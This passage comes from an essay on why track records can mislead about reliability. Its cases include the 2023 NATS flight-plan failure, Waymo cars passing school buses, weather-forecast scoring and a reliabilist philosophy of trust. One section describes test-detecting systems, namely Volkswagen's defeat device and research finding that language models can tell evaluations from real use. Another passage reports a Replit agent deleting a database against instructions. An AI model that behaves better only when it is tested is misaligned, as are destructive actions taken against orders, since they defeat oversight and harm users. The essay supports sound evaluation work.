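A track record can also fail to reveal a fault in a system whose job has not changed. NATS, the company that controls air traffic over the United Kingdom, has a system that converts airlines' flight plans into a form its controllers' computers can use. The system came into service in September 2018 and had, according to NATS, processed over 15 million flight plans without causing a delay when one plan stopped it on 28 August 2023.

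The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Flight plans describe a route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains that Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, had added waypoints to the airline's list, as it normally does. The NATS software then had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace.

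The software found the entry point without difficulty. For the exit, it tried the waypoints SITET and then ETRAT, and rejected both because they were not on the airline's original list. It then tried Deauville, on the French coast, which has the code DVL. It accepted Deauville because DVL was on the original list, but there the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass about six hours before it reached Britain.

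The software's data now showed a flight leaving British airspace before entering it. The software treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same flight plan and also disconnected itself. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour, while the software normally handled about 800 an hour at busy times. Nobody reported a safety incident, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people.

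Restarting the system didn't help, because the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and shut down. A demand that had not occurred once in 15 million was now the first after every restart. Automatic processing resumed almost six hours after the shutdown.

NATS lists six attributes that a flight plan must have to cause this failure. The route has to include two waypoints with the same code, both outside British airspace and on opposite sides of it, and one of them has to be near the point of exit. The airline's list has to include the earlier waypoint but omit both the later one and the real exit point. None of these attributes is very unusual on its own. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, and the flight operated regularly, on a route that varied a little from day to day.

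Random testing is a poor way to find such a combination. If the combination occurs about once in 15 million plans, 400,000 plans have less than a 3 percent chance of including it. The software version that failed had passed tests on more than 400,000 plans, including some with other arrangements of duplicated waypoints.

NATS's own design guide described how the software should handle a flight plan with this combination, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left that step out of the code by mistake. A tester who worked through the guide line by line could have written a flight plan to check it. The review panel said it would have expected the supplier and NATS to test this step. NATS says the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict, which is fair as a comment on random tests.

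In June 2024 NATS ran the plan through the original 2018 software and found that it did not fail. A separate check in that version detected that the route made no sense and passed the plan to staff while the software processed the rest of the queue. That check was missing after the supplier rewrote part of the software in 2021.

NATS nevertheless kept its figure of one failure in about 15 million plans, because no such plan had arrived between 2018 and 2021 either. The figure is a reasonable estimate of q, the share of plans with this combination, since q depends on the traffic and not on the software. But it is a poor measure of the software's reliability. For a plan of this kind, f was zero until 2021 and one afterwards, so the figure combines the records of two versions of the software, one that could handle such a plan and one that had the fault.

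### Waymo and school buses

The failures of Waymo's driverless taxis around school buses raise a different problem, because they are frequent enough for people to notice but hardly affect the crash figure people usually quote. In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its taxis had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, in a statement partly quoted in TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*.

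American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia did not stop properly. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year. In one, according to The Robot Report, the car passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it.

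Waymo traced some of the cases to a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated its software on 17 November and said its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The district told NHTSA about five cases later that month. In December Waymo made the update a formal recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

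Another case followed on 12 January 2026, on a clear, dry morning in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it from video. A Waymo car with nobody inside came towards a bus that was picking up students, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

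On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced that it was examining whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

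According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), none of the school bus cases known by late January 2026 involved a collision, so they add nothing to Waymo's crash rate. From the crash rate alone, no one could tell a car that always stopped for school buses from one that regularly passed them until one of the cars hit a child.

### Reliable over what range

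Philosophers faced this problem well before driverless cars existed. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* defines a reliable process as one that produces a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism applies the same idea to opaque computer systems.

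But a ratio has to be calculated over a set of cases, and the same process belongs to many sets. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection in their 1998 paper *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Suppose a man looks out of his window and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside. He has used his eyesight, which is right about most things. He has also identified a tree by its leaves, which he may do much less reliably, and identified a nearby maple in good light, which he may do very well. Each description gives a different success rate for the same act of looking. A detailed enough description fits only this one occasion, so the rate is either 0 or 100 percent. Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to choose among the descriptions.

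Stefan Buijsman took up the question for algorithms in 2024. Durán quotes his conclusion that asking how reliable a process is requires a way to determine the "range of evaluation". Buijsman would count only cases that concern the same sort of belief and have inputs similar to the actual one. He argues against counting every possible input because an AI system may be reliable over a wide range of ordinary inputs and useless outside that range.

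Waymo's record shows how much depends on the choice.

| Cases included | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| All driving, counting crashes that injure pedestrians | Twelve times fewer than human drivers, according to Waymo |
| Stopped school buses, counting collisions | None among the cases known by late January 2026 |
| Stopped school buses, counting illegal passing | At least 19 cases in Austin and 6 in Atlanta |
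| Stopped school buses since March 2026, counting citations | None, according to Waymo |

A parent might instead want to include all driving near schools, which would add a January 2026 incident in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school.

Calculating a failure rate from the school bus counts would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars had met. Nineteen violations in 1,000 encounters would be a rate of about 2 percent, and nineteen in 100,000 about 0.02 percent. Waymo's claim to do better than people around school buses may be true. On 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. A fair comparison would also need the rate for human drivers on the same roads.

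Buijsman's proposal gives a sensible answer for a child about to cross in front of a bus. The child's safety depends on how Waymo's cars behave at stopped school buses, not on their millions of uneventful miles elsewhere. But a narrow range contains fewer cases. The n in the 3/n formula becomes the number of encounters with stopped school buses, so even a record with no failures would support only a weak upper limit on the failure rate.

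Someone making a decision can settle the matter more easily than a philosopher who wants a general theory, because the decision determines the range. A city that wants fewer road injuries has good reason to look at all driving, while a school district has to look at school buses. The two can reach opposite conclusions about the same cars without either making a mistake.

Similarity is harder to settle because someone has to decide which features make two inputs similar. When nobody fully understands the system, they may overlook the feature that matters. The Ariane 5 engineers considered its first flight similar enough to an Ariane 4 flight for the unit's purposes.

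### Systems that detect a test

A system's failures can depend on whether it is being tested. If a system detects tests and behaves better during them, every demand in the test record falls outside the region where it misbehaves, while almost every demand in real use falls inside it. More tests of the same kind would then add successes to the record without revealing how the system behaves in real use.

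Volkswagen deliberately built software like this into its diesel cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the software detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't show how much the cars emitted on the road. Researchers discovered the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on roads.

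A language model may be able to detect a test even if no one planned for it to, since test questions often have a recognisable style. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a large collection of transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people.

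The experiment shows that a tester cannot assume the models are unable to tell tests from real use. It does not show that they behave differently when they detect a test, and a record misleads only if they do. But a tester who wants the record to apply to real use still has to make the tests hard to distinguish from real use, or sample real use directly, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars.

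### Keeping to the conditions of the record

Defenders of track records can reply to most of these cases that a record supports using the system in the conditions where the record was collected, so operators should keep the system to those conditions. The formula supports this reply, because the failure rate stays the same as long as the q's and the software do.

Operators already do this. Waymo's cars drive without a human only in particular areas and conditions. The Austin school district asked Waymo to also stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, which would have kept the cars away from many of the stopped buses without changing the rest of their driving or the record that supports it. According to the district, Waymo refused. Whether or not Waymo was right to refuse, the restriction was practical, because everyone knew which situation was causing trouble and could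 avoid most of it with a map and a timetable.

Ariane 5 is a harder test of the reply. An engineer who wanted to use the inertial unit only in conditions covered by its track record would first have had to list those conditions. Temperature and vibration would surely have been on the list, and the unit had passed environmental tests more severe than Ariane 5 required. The project's partners also knew about the new trajectory and had discussed whether to put it in the specification. But they did not recognise that it affected a calculation that had no purpose after lift-off.

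If the engineer had applied the rule strictly, the trajectory would have counted as a new condition. But much else about any new rocket would have counted too, so the unit could never have flown on anything except Ariane 4. If the engineer had counted only the differences that somebody considered important, Ariane 5 would have passed. Applying the rule sensibly requires knowing which differences matter, and a record of successful flights doesn't contain that information.

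The Inquiry Board wanted every supplier of mission-critical equipment to declare the limits that result from how the equipment works. If the supplier had stated the largest horizontal bias the software could handle, an engineer could have compared it with the planned flight, seen the problem, and kept the unit within safe conditions. That limit would have come from the code, not from the unit's history.

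A defender could answer that nobody needed to read the code. Measurements from Ariane 4 flights would have shown how fast that rocket gained horizontal speed, and the plans for Ariane 5 showed that it would gain it five times as quickly. Engineers can automate such comparisons with a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a value falls outside the recorded range. This is a good precaution, and comparing horizontal speeds before the launch could well have prevented the accident.

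A monitor that flags only unfamiliar features would not have helped NATS, because each feature of the flight from Los Angeles was ordinary and only the combination was new. A monitor that flags every new combination would go off almost constantly, because 40 yes-or-no features can combine in about a trillion ways, and 15 million flight plans can include at most one in 73,000 of them.

After the failure, engineers added filters to catch any flight plan with the same combination before it reached NATS's software. They knew what to filter out because they had the flight plan that had caused the failure. A corrected version of the software followed about three weeks after the shutdown.

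## Forecasting systems: average accuracy and rare extremes

Nearly every weather forecast is wrong by some amount, so counting failures is a poor way to judge a forecasting system. Its track record is usually an average error over many days and places. Most days are ordinary, so the average mainly measures how well the system forecasts ordinary weather, but people need warnings most for heatwaves and hurricanes.

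### Two models over 1,000 days

The simplest score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, and it gives large errors more weight. An error of 20 degrees adds 20 times as much as an error of 1 degree to the mean absolute error, but 400 times as much to the average squared error.

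Suppose two models forecast the next day's temperature for 1,000 days, two of which are extremely hot. Model A is wrong by 1 degree every day. Model B is wrong by 0.9 degrees on the 998 ordinary days and by 20 degrees on the two extreme ones.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Root-mean-square error | 1.0 | 1.27 |

B has the lower mean absolute error because the two extreme days make up only 4 percent of its total absolute error, but it has the higher root-mean-square error because they make up half of its total squared error. Choosing between these scores means judging how much worse large errors are than small ones, since squaring counts one error of 20 degrees as equal to 400 errors of 1 degree. Whether that weighting is right depends on how the errors affect people.

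Squaring the errors doesn't always give extreme days enough weight either. If B had been wrong by 9 degrees on the two hottest days, it would have had the better score on both measures, even though an error that large in a heatwave could leave hospitals unprepared.

### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts give a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of rain. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

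Ordinary days dominate this score too. Over the same 1,000 days, a forecaster who never gives any chance of extreme heat scores 0.002, which looks almost perfect. Another forecaster gives a 50 percent chance on six days, including both of the extreme ones, and no chance on the rest. These forecasts are much more useful, but they score 0.0015, an improvement of only 0.0005. Meteorologists often report a skill score instead, which is the percentage improvement over a reference forecast. Here it is 25 percent, which makes the difference easier to see but still depends on two extreme days.

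So few extremes are weak evidence that a model forecasts them reliably. Suppose a model has forecast five extremes without a miss. The exact version of the earlier formula for a clean record puts the upper limit on its true miss rate at 45 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit below 10 percent would take 29 extremes without a miss, or about 40 years at two extremes every 1,000 days.

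### A model that had never met a strong storm

Researchers can learn more about how a model handles extremes by controlling which ones they include in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an AI forecasting model trained on data from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

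The researchers trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. They trained a second after removing every sample in which the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three categories, along with a quarter of the data. To check whether the smaller amount of data mattered, they trained a third version after removing a quarter of the samples at random but keeping all the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023.

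All three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so their average scores would not have identified the one trained without strong storms. The difference showed in their forecasts for Hurricane Lee, a 2023 storm whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from the other two versions had Lee reaching Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and none had it reaching Category 5 within the five-day forecast.

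The results were similar across all 20 storms. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm that was already stronger than anything tropical in the training data, this version predicted that it would weaken. It still predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the version trained on all the data, so a user would have known where the storm was going but had no sign that its predicted strength was badly wrong.

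Two other versions were trained without strong storms from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They forecast strong storms in that region much better than the version trained without any strong storms, so FourCastNet could apply some of what it had learned in one ocean to another. As a real example, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had happened elsewhere.

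Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model and one kind of extreme. They expected other models to behave the same way because all of them learn in similar ways, but later models give reason to doubt this.

### Forecasting new records

Zhang and colleagues studied models trained on data from which nothing had been removed. They defined a record as a temperature or wind speed more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid square and calendar month. By this definition, there were 162,751 heat records on land outside Antarctica in 2020. That is a large sample, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares. These records made up only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked that year, so they hardly affect a model's average accuracy.

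The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Across all land temperatures in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower root-mean-square errors than HRES for most forecast lengths. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three AI models at almost every length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors were larger the further a temperature went beyond the old record.

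Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models had a structural problem with extrapolation, or predicting conditions beyond those in the training data. They suggested that physics-based models avoid this problem because physical laws still hold in record-breaking conditions.

### Judging forecasts only by disasters

Scoring only the days when an extreme occurred rewards forecasters who always predict one. A forecaster who gives a 100 percent chance of extreme heat every morning has a perfect score on the two extreme days, but a Brier score of 0.998 over all 1,000 days, almost the worst possible. Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). They write that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

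Judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme also makes good forecasts look bad. Suppose that on many similar mornings, the afternoon is equally likely to reach any temperature between 25 and 35 degrees. The single forecast with the lowest root-mean-square error is 30. On afternoons above 33 degrees, that forecast is too low by 4 degrees on average, and on afternoons above 34 degrees, by 4.5. The average error grows as the threshold rises, even though no better single forecast was possible from the same information.

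Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, think averaging accounts for at least part of what Zhang and colleagues found. Developers usually train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, which teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and that average rarely reaches a record. HRES can reach one because it simulates a single possible outcome. ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of 50 slightly different forecasts that show the range of possible weather. On heat records, HRES had much lower errors than the ensemble's average. Both come from the same physics-based system, so a lack of physics can't explain the difference.

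Zhang and colleagues took precautions against the dilemma. They reported the errors over all days and made a separate comparison that counted false alarms, in which HRES also did better. They also looked only at cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, and HRES was still more accurate. These checks make it unlikely that HRES did better just by predicting too many extremes. But the checks don't remove the difference between a single simulation and an average, so the evidence for a structural limit is weaker than the paper suggests.

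### Weighted scores

A better way to judge forecasts of extremes is to score every day but count only the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a place where the record is 40 degrees and the forecast is a range of temperatures centred on 41, with an 84 percent chance of a new record.

The usual score for such a forecast, the continuous ranked probability score, in effect adds up a Brier score for every possible temperature. It compares the forecast's probability of exceeding 30 degrees, 31 degrees and so on with what happened. A threshold-weighted score counts only the temperatures from 40 upwards. If the day reaches 43, the forecast loses points for giving too little chance to temperatures that high. If the day reaches only 38, it loses points for the 84 percent chance it gave to a record. A forecaster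 who always predicts extreme heat therefore loses points on every ordinary day.

The tester has to set the threshold before seeing the results. Weighting also makes the choice of severity explicit, because the tester has to state which temperatures matter.

Both teams used scores of this kind to test newer AI systems that produce ensembles. Wessel and colleagues tested two such systems on land temperatures in 2022. For heat records three days ahead, the AI systems had Brier scores 21 and 24 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble. A standard statistical correction improved the ECMWF forecasts by 14 percent. Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to forecast records poorly too. These results are good evidence against that prediction, at least for heat in one year.

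Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also on weather from 2022, and found them better than ECMWF's for both heat and cold records. The results for wind were mixed. For heat records two days ahead, about 99 percent of the gain by one system, Google's WeatherNext 2, came from cases in which no record fell, mostly because it gave fewer false alarms. This improvement matters because people stop listening to a forecaster who keeps warning of heat that never comes, but it doesn't show that the system is better when a record does fall.

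For heat well beyond the old records, WeatherNext 2 had a weighted score 61 percent better than ECMWF's ensemble. But only 28 cases that year were that hot, and on those its average error was 18 percent worse. ECMWF's ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so it did well when the heat came but badly otherwise. The 28 cases may also include neighbouring squares in the same heatwave, which would make them weaker evidence than 28 separate events.

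Testers also have to know what the weather actually was, and sources can disagree. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with the estimates that ECMWF uses to start its own forecasts. ERA5 had 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's estimates had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI systems clearly outperformed ECMWF's forecasts when judged by ECMWF's estimates, but the results were mixed under ERA5. The AI systems also did better when judged by readings from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the stations' records were still hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for ECMWF's ensemble. Some of these misses probably occurred because a forecast for a whole grid square can't match every thermometer in it.

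### Hurricanes

Among weather extremes, AI models have their best record on hurricanes. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind system. Most of the paper's authors work for Google, but some are from the US National Hurricane Center and Britain's Met Office. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the system's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were wrong by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 kilometres for ECMWF's ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model, a gain about as large as conventional models had made in ten years.

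Since June 2025, Google has published the system's forecasts as they are made, so others can check them. The system was the best model for storm tracks in 2025, according to ClickOrlando (2026), summarising the National Hurricane Center's review of the season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by 6 September it was again ahead of every other public model for tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

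Physics-based models can also fail on extreme storms. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica as one of the season's three Category 5 storms. The main American physics-based model kept predicting that Melissa would turn out to sea, and Gizmodo quotes a hurricane specialist who put the model's average five-day error at more than 500 miles. Google's system was the best individual model for Melissa's track, according to NOAA, the parent agency of the National Hurricane Center.

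But a model that forecasts storm tracks well doesn't necessarily forecast their strength well. ECMWF's AI model forecast tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found a similar difference in FGN, a Google weather model. They scored the 41 of 53 storms in 2025 that appeared in enough of the forecasts. FGN forecast the track better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 percent of them, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

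A cyclone's track depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are common, so a model can learn to predict tracks without training on many violent storms. Strength is harder to learn because the global data blur the strongest winds. Alet and colleagues therefore also trained their system on observations of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. This worked, which is consistent with the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which forecasts of strong storms depended on whether the training data included such storms.

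A low average track error can also hide large errors on rare kinds of storm track. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks more accurately overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but less accurately for the few storms that turned suddenly.

Alet and colleagues used the critical success index to score forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. The index divides the number of correct warnings by the total number of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. It excludes days with neither rapid intensification nor a warning, so those days can't improve the score. WeatherNext Cyclones raised the score from just under 0.3 to 0.5, which is a large improvement, but at 0.5 there is still one false alarm or miss for every correct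 warning.

Very strong storms are also rare. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, too few on their own to show that a model has a low miss rate. Alet and colleagues have much more evidence, because they measured the size of each error and included weaker storms from around the world. How well the results for weaker storms apply to the strongest ones depends on how similar the storms are. The developers also retrained the system for each test year, so the results combine several versions.

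According to the National Weather Service, the National Hurricane Center tested the AI models with its partners before using them, then gave them to forecasters as guidance alongside other models. It therefore did not rely on the published scores alone. When Alet and colleagues added their system to the centre's usual average of several models, the track error fell by 28 percent on average and the intensity error by 6 percent.

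### Google Flu Trends

A forecasting record can also go out of date because the system's data source changes. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Its estimates were available sooner than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The first version of Google Flu Trends matched past figures well, partly because it had picked up searches that rise in winter for reasons other than flu. It then missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google updated it, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and by February 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures.

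*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) argued that changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause of the system's errors. For example, Google had started to suggest additional search terms, which could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill. The same number of searches no longer meant the same amount of flu, so the system's earlier accuracy was a poor guide to its current accuracy. By then, three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu than Google did. The paper found that Google could have corrected much of the error by combining its estimates with those figures and recalibrating regularly. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

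## How bad the failures are, and whether one grave error outweighs a good record

Squaring a forecast's errors gives the large ones more weight, but that weight depends only on the size of the errors, not on their effect on people. When failures can injure someone, engineers usually estimate the harm and combine it with the failure rate.

### Expected harm

A system's expected harm is the rate of each kind of failure multiplied by its severity, added up over all the kinds:

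expected harm = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ + …

Suppose two infusion pumps, machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein, each fail ten times in a million uses. Every failure of pump A delays a dose by a few minutes, which the hospital counts as one unit of harm. Nine of pump B's ten failures do the same, but the other one gives the patient a fatal overdose, which the hospital counts as 10,000 units.

| Per million uses | Pump A | Pump B |
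|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 10 |
| Harm from delays | 10 | 9 |
| Harm from overdoses | 0 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 10,009 |

The figure of 10,000 is a judgement, and another hospital might choose a different one. But even if a death counted as only 1,000 delays, pump B would do about 100 times as much harm as pump A.

The hospital is unlikely to learn this from a track record. A record of 100,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of containing no overdose. In that case, an estimate based on the failures in the record would put pump B's expected harm at about 10 units per million uses, a thousandth of the true figure. If the record does contain an overdose, the same method gives at least 100,000 units, about ten times the true figure.

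By the 3/n formula, after 100,000 uses without an overdose, the hospital can be 95 percent confident only that the overdose rate is below 30 per million, which would allow up to 300,000 units of harm per million uses. To show with the same confidence that overdoses do no more harm than ten delays per million uses, the hospital would need three billion uses without an overdose. If an overdose were ten times as bad, the hospital would need 30 billion.

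### A safety score for AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar calculation to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or buying things. Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes, which counts a formatting mistake and a deleted file as equal failures. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a working database despite instructions not to.

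Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A language model rates the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). They leave this score out of their overall measure of reliability because an agent that is safe 99 percent of the time and catastrophic the other 1 percent could still have a good average.

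Keeping the score separate is sensible, but its scale has a similar problem. The worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. If the pumps' delays were rated low and the overdose high, pump B would appear to do 30 percent more harm than pump A, although by the hospital's figures it does a thousand times more. An agent with high-severity violations in 1 percent of tasks gets the same score as one with low-severity violations in 4 percent. Anyone worried about catastrophes would do better to look at the rate of high-severity violations alone.

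### The case for trusting a source that is usually right

Pump B is much more dangerous than pump A, but it is not obviously less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends. Both pumps function as intended in all but ten of a million uses. A hospital could therefore refuse to buy pump B and still accept that a nurse is justified in believing what its display shows.

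Goldman's process reliabilism offers the best defence of that position. Philosophers had traditionally thought that a belief is justified only if the person who holds it can give reasons for it. Goldman required only that a reliable process had produced the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who sort newly hatched chicks by sex. A skilled sorter is nearly always right but can't explain how she does it, and it seems odd to deny that she knows which chicks are male. If she doesn't need to understand her own method, users of a computer system may not need to understand it either.

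Reliabilists also accept that reliable processes sometimes go wrong. Eyesight, memory and the word of other people have all led to fatal mistakes, yet people are still justified in relying on them. If one grave error were enough to disqualify a source, no source would qualify. A defender of track records can fairly ask why a computer should be held to a higher standard than human eyesight.

Goldman treated past results only as evidence of reliability, which depends on how often a process would be right over many realistic cases. Suppose that a man blind from birth gains perfect sight through surgery. He wakes up, sees a lifelike stuffed cat, hears a meow and believes that the cat is real. He is terrified of cats and dies of a heart attack. His eyesight produced only one belief, which was false, but it was not unreliable. Goldman mostly assumed that the observed success rate would continue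 across realistic cases. Reliabilists still disagree about what justifies this assumption and about which cases to include.

The usual definition of reliability, which Palermos restates in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, depends on how many beliefs are true and how many are false, but not on how bad the false ones are. Durán and Formanek borrow an example from Goldman in which a reliable espresso machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good. A machine that poisons one cup in a million would also count as reliable, since its next cup is very likely to be good.

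### Four sources of evidence

Computational reliabilism makes an important change to Goldman's idea, which requires a process to be reliable but doesn't require the believer to be able to show that it is. Durán and Formanek expect researchers to give reasons for thinking that their methods are reliable, as scientists normally do, and they list four sources of such reasons.

Verification checks that a program correctly solves the intended equations, and validation compares its results with real-world measurements. Durán and Formanek consider these methods strong evidence because they depend on mathematics.

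In robustness analysis, researchers build several different models of the same thing and look for results that the models share. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one represented individual people and the other divided the population into areas connected by travel. The second simulation put the share of people infected 5 to 10 percent higher. The agreement on the peak suggests that its predicted timing did not depend on the simplifications in either model.

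The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations is the source closest to a track record, but it mainly covers which methods have worked and which have failed, such as ways of designing a simulated network. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one.

Expert knowledge is weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. It counts for more in fields such as climate science, where researchers have too little data to validate their simulations fully. Durán and Formanek do not say how to measure how much each source adds.

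The other three sources can reveal what a track record misses. An engineer who verified pump B's dose calculation at its extreme values might find the overdose even if no patient had ever received one.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) says that reliability is a tendency to produce true outputs and "not merely a matter of track record". He discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, and the network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups, so it would rank a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's about 95 percent of the time. To check for overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training data, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels. Its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about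 what guessing would achieve.

Durán still calls the network unreliable, because it contained no concept of what makes someone a criminal and no scientific theory of crime supported it. Someone who judged reliability only by the proportion of correct outputs would struggle to explain what was wrong with it.

### Humphreys's objection

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies computational reliabilism to people working with AI systems. It describes a system's reliability as giving users "defeasible reasons" to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn. Paul Humphreys argued that a single error can overturn such reasons.

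Humphreys made this argument in a 2020 talk about neural networks, which Durán quotes at length. He was open to judging computers by their results. In 2004 he had written that computational science would have to stop insisting that people be able to follow every step, and he defined a reliable process as one that produces a high proportion of accurate outputs. But he thought that an agent's successes had to be "balanced with the severity of the errors". He used the term *statistically insignificant but serious error* for an error too rare to move the error rate but grave enough to undermine trust in the system. He argued that after such an error, the system no longer provides a basis for knowledge.

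Durán gives the example of a program that identifies suspects by their faces. It has an excellent record, and then it picks out an innocent person. The error rate hardly changes, but the consequences for that person could be terrible, depending partly on the other evidence. DNA may clear the suspect, but in a case without DNA the program's answer could decide the verdict.

An error can be serious because it does great harm or because it is wildly wrong, and each raises a different objection. A student who answers 99 geography questions correctly and then puts Brazil in Europe has harmed nobody, but her teacher would wonder how she got the other answers. A program that confuses two people who look alike has made an understandable mistake, even if an innocent person goes to prison as a result. The NATS software was wildly wrong, since no air traffic controller would confuse a lake in North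 Dakota with a town on the French coast.

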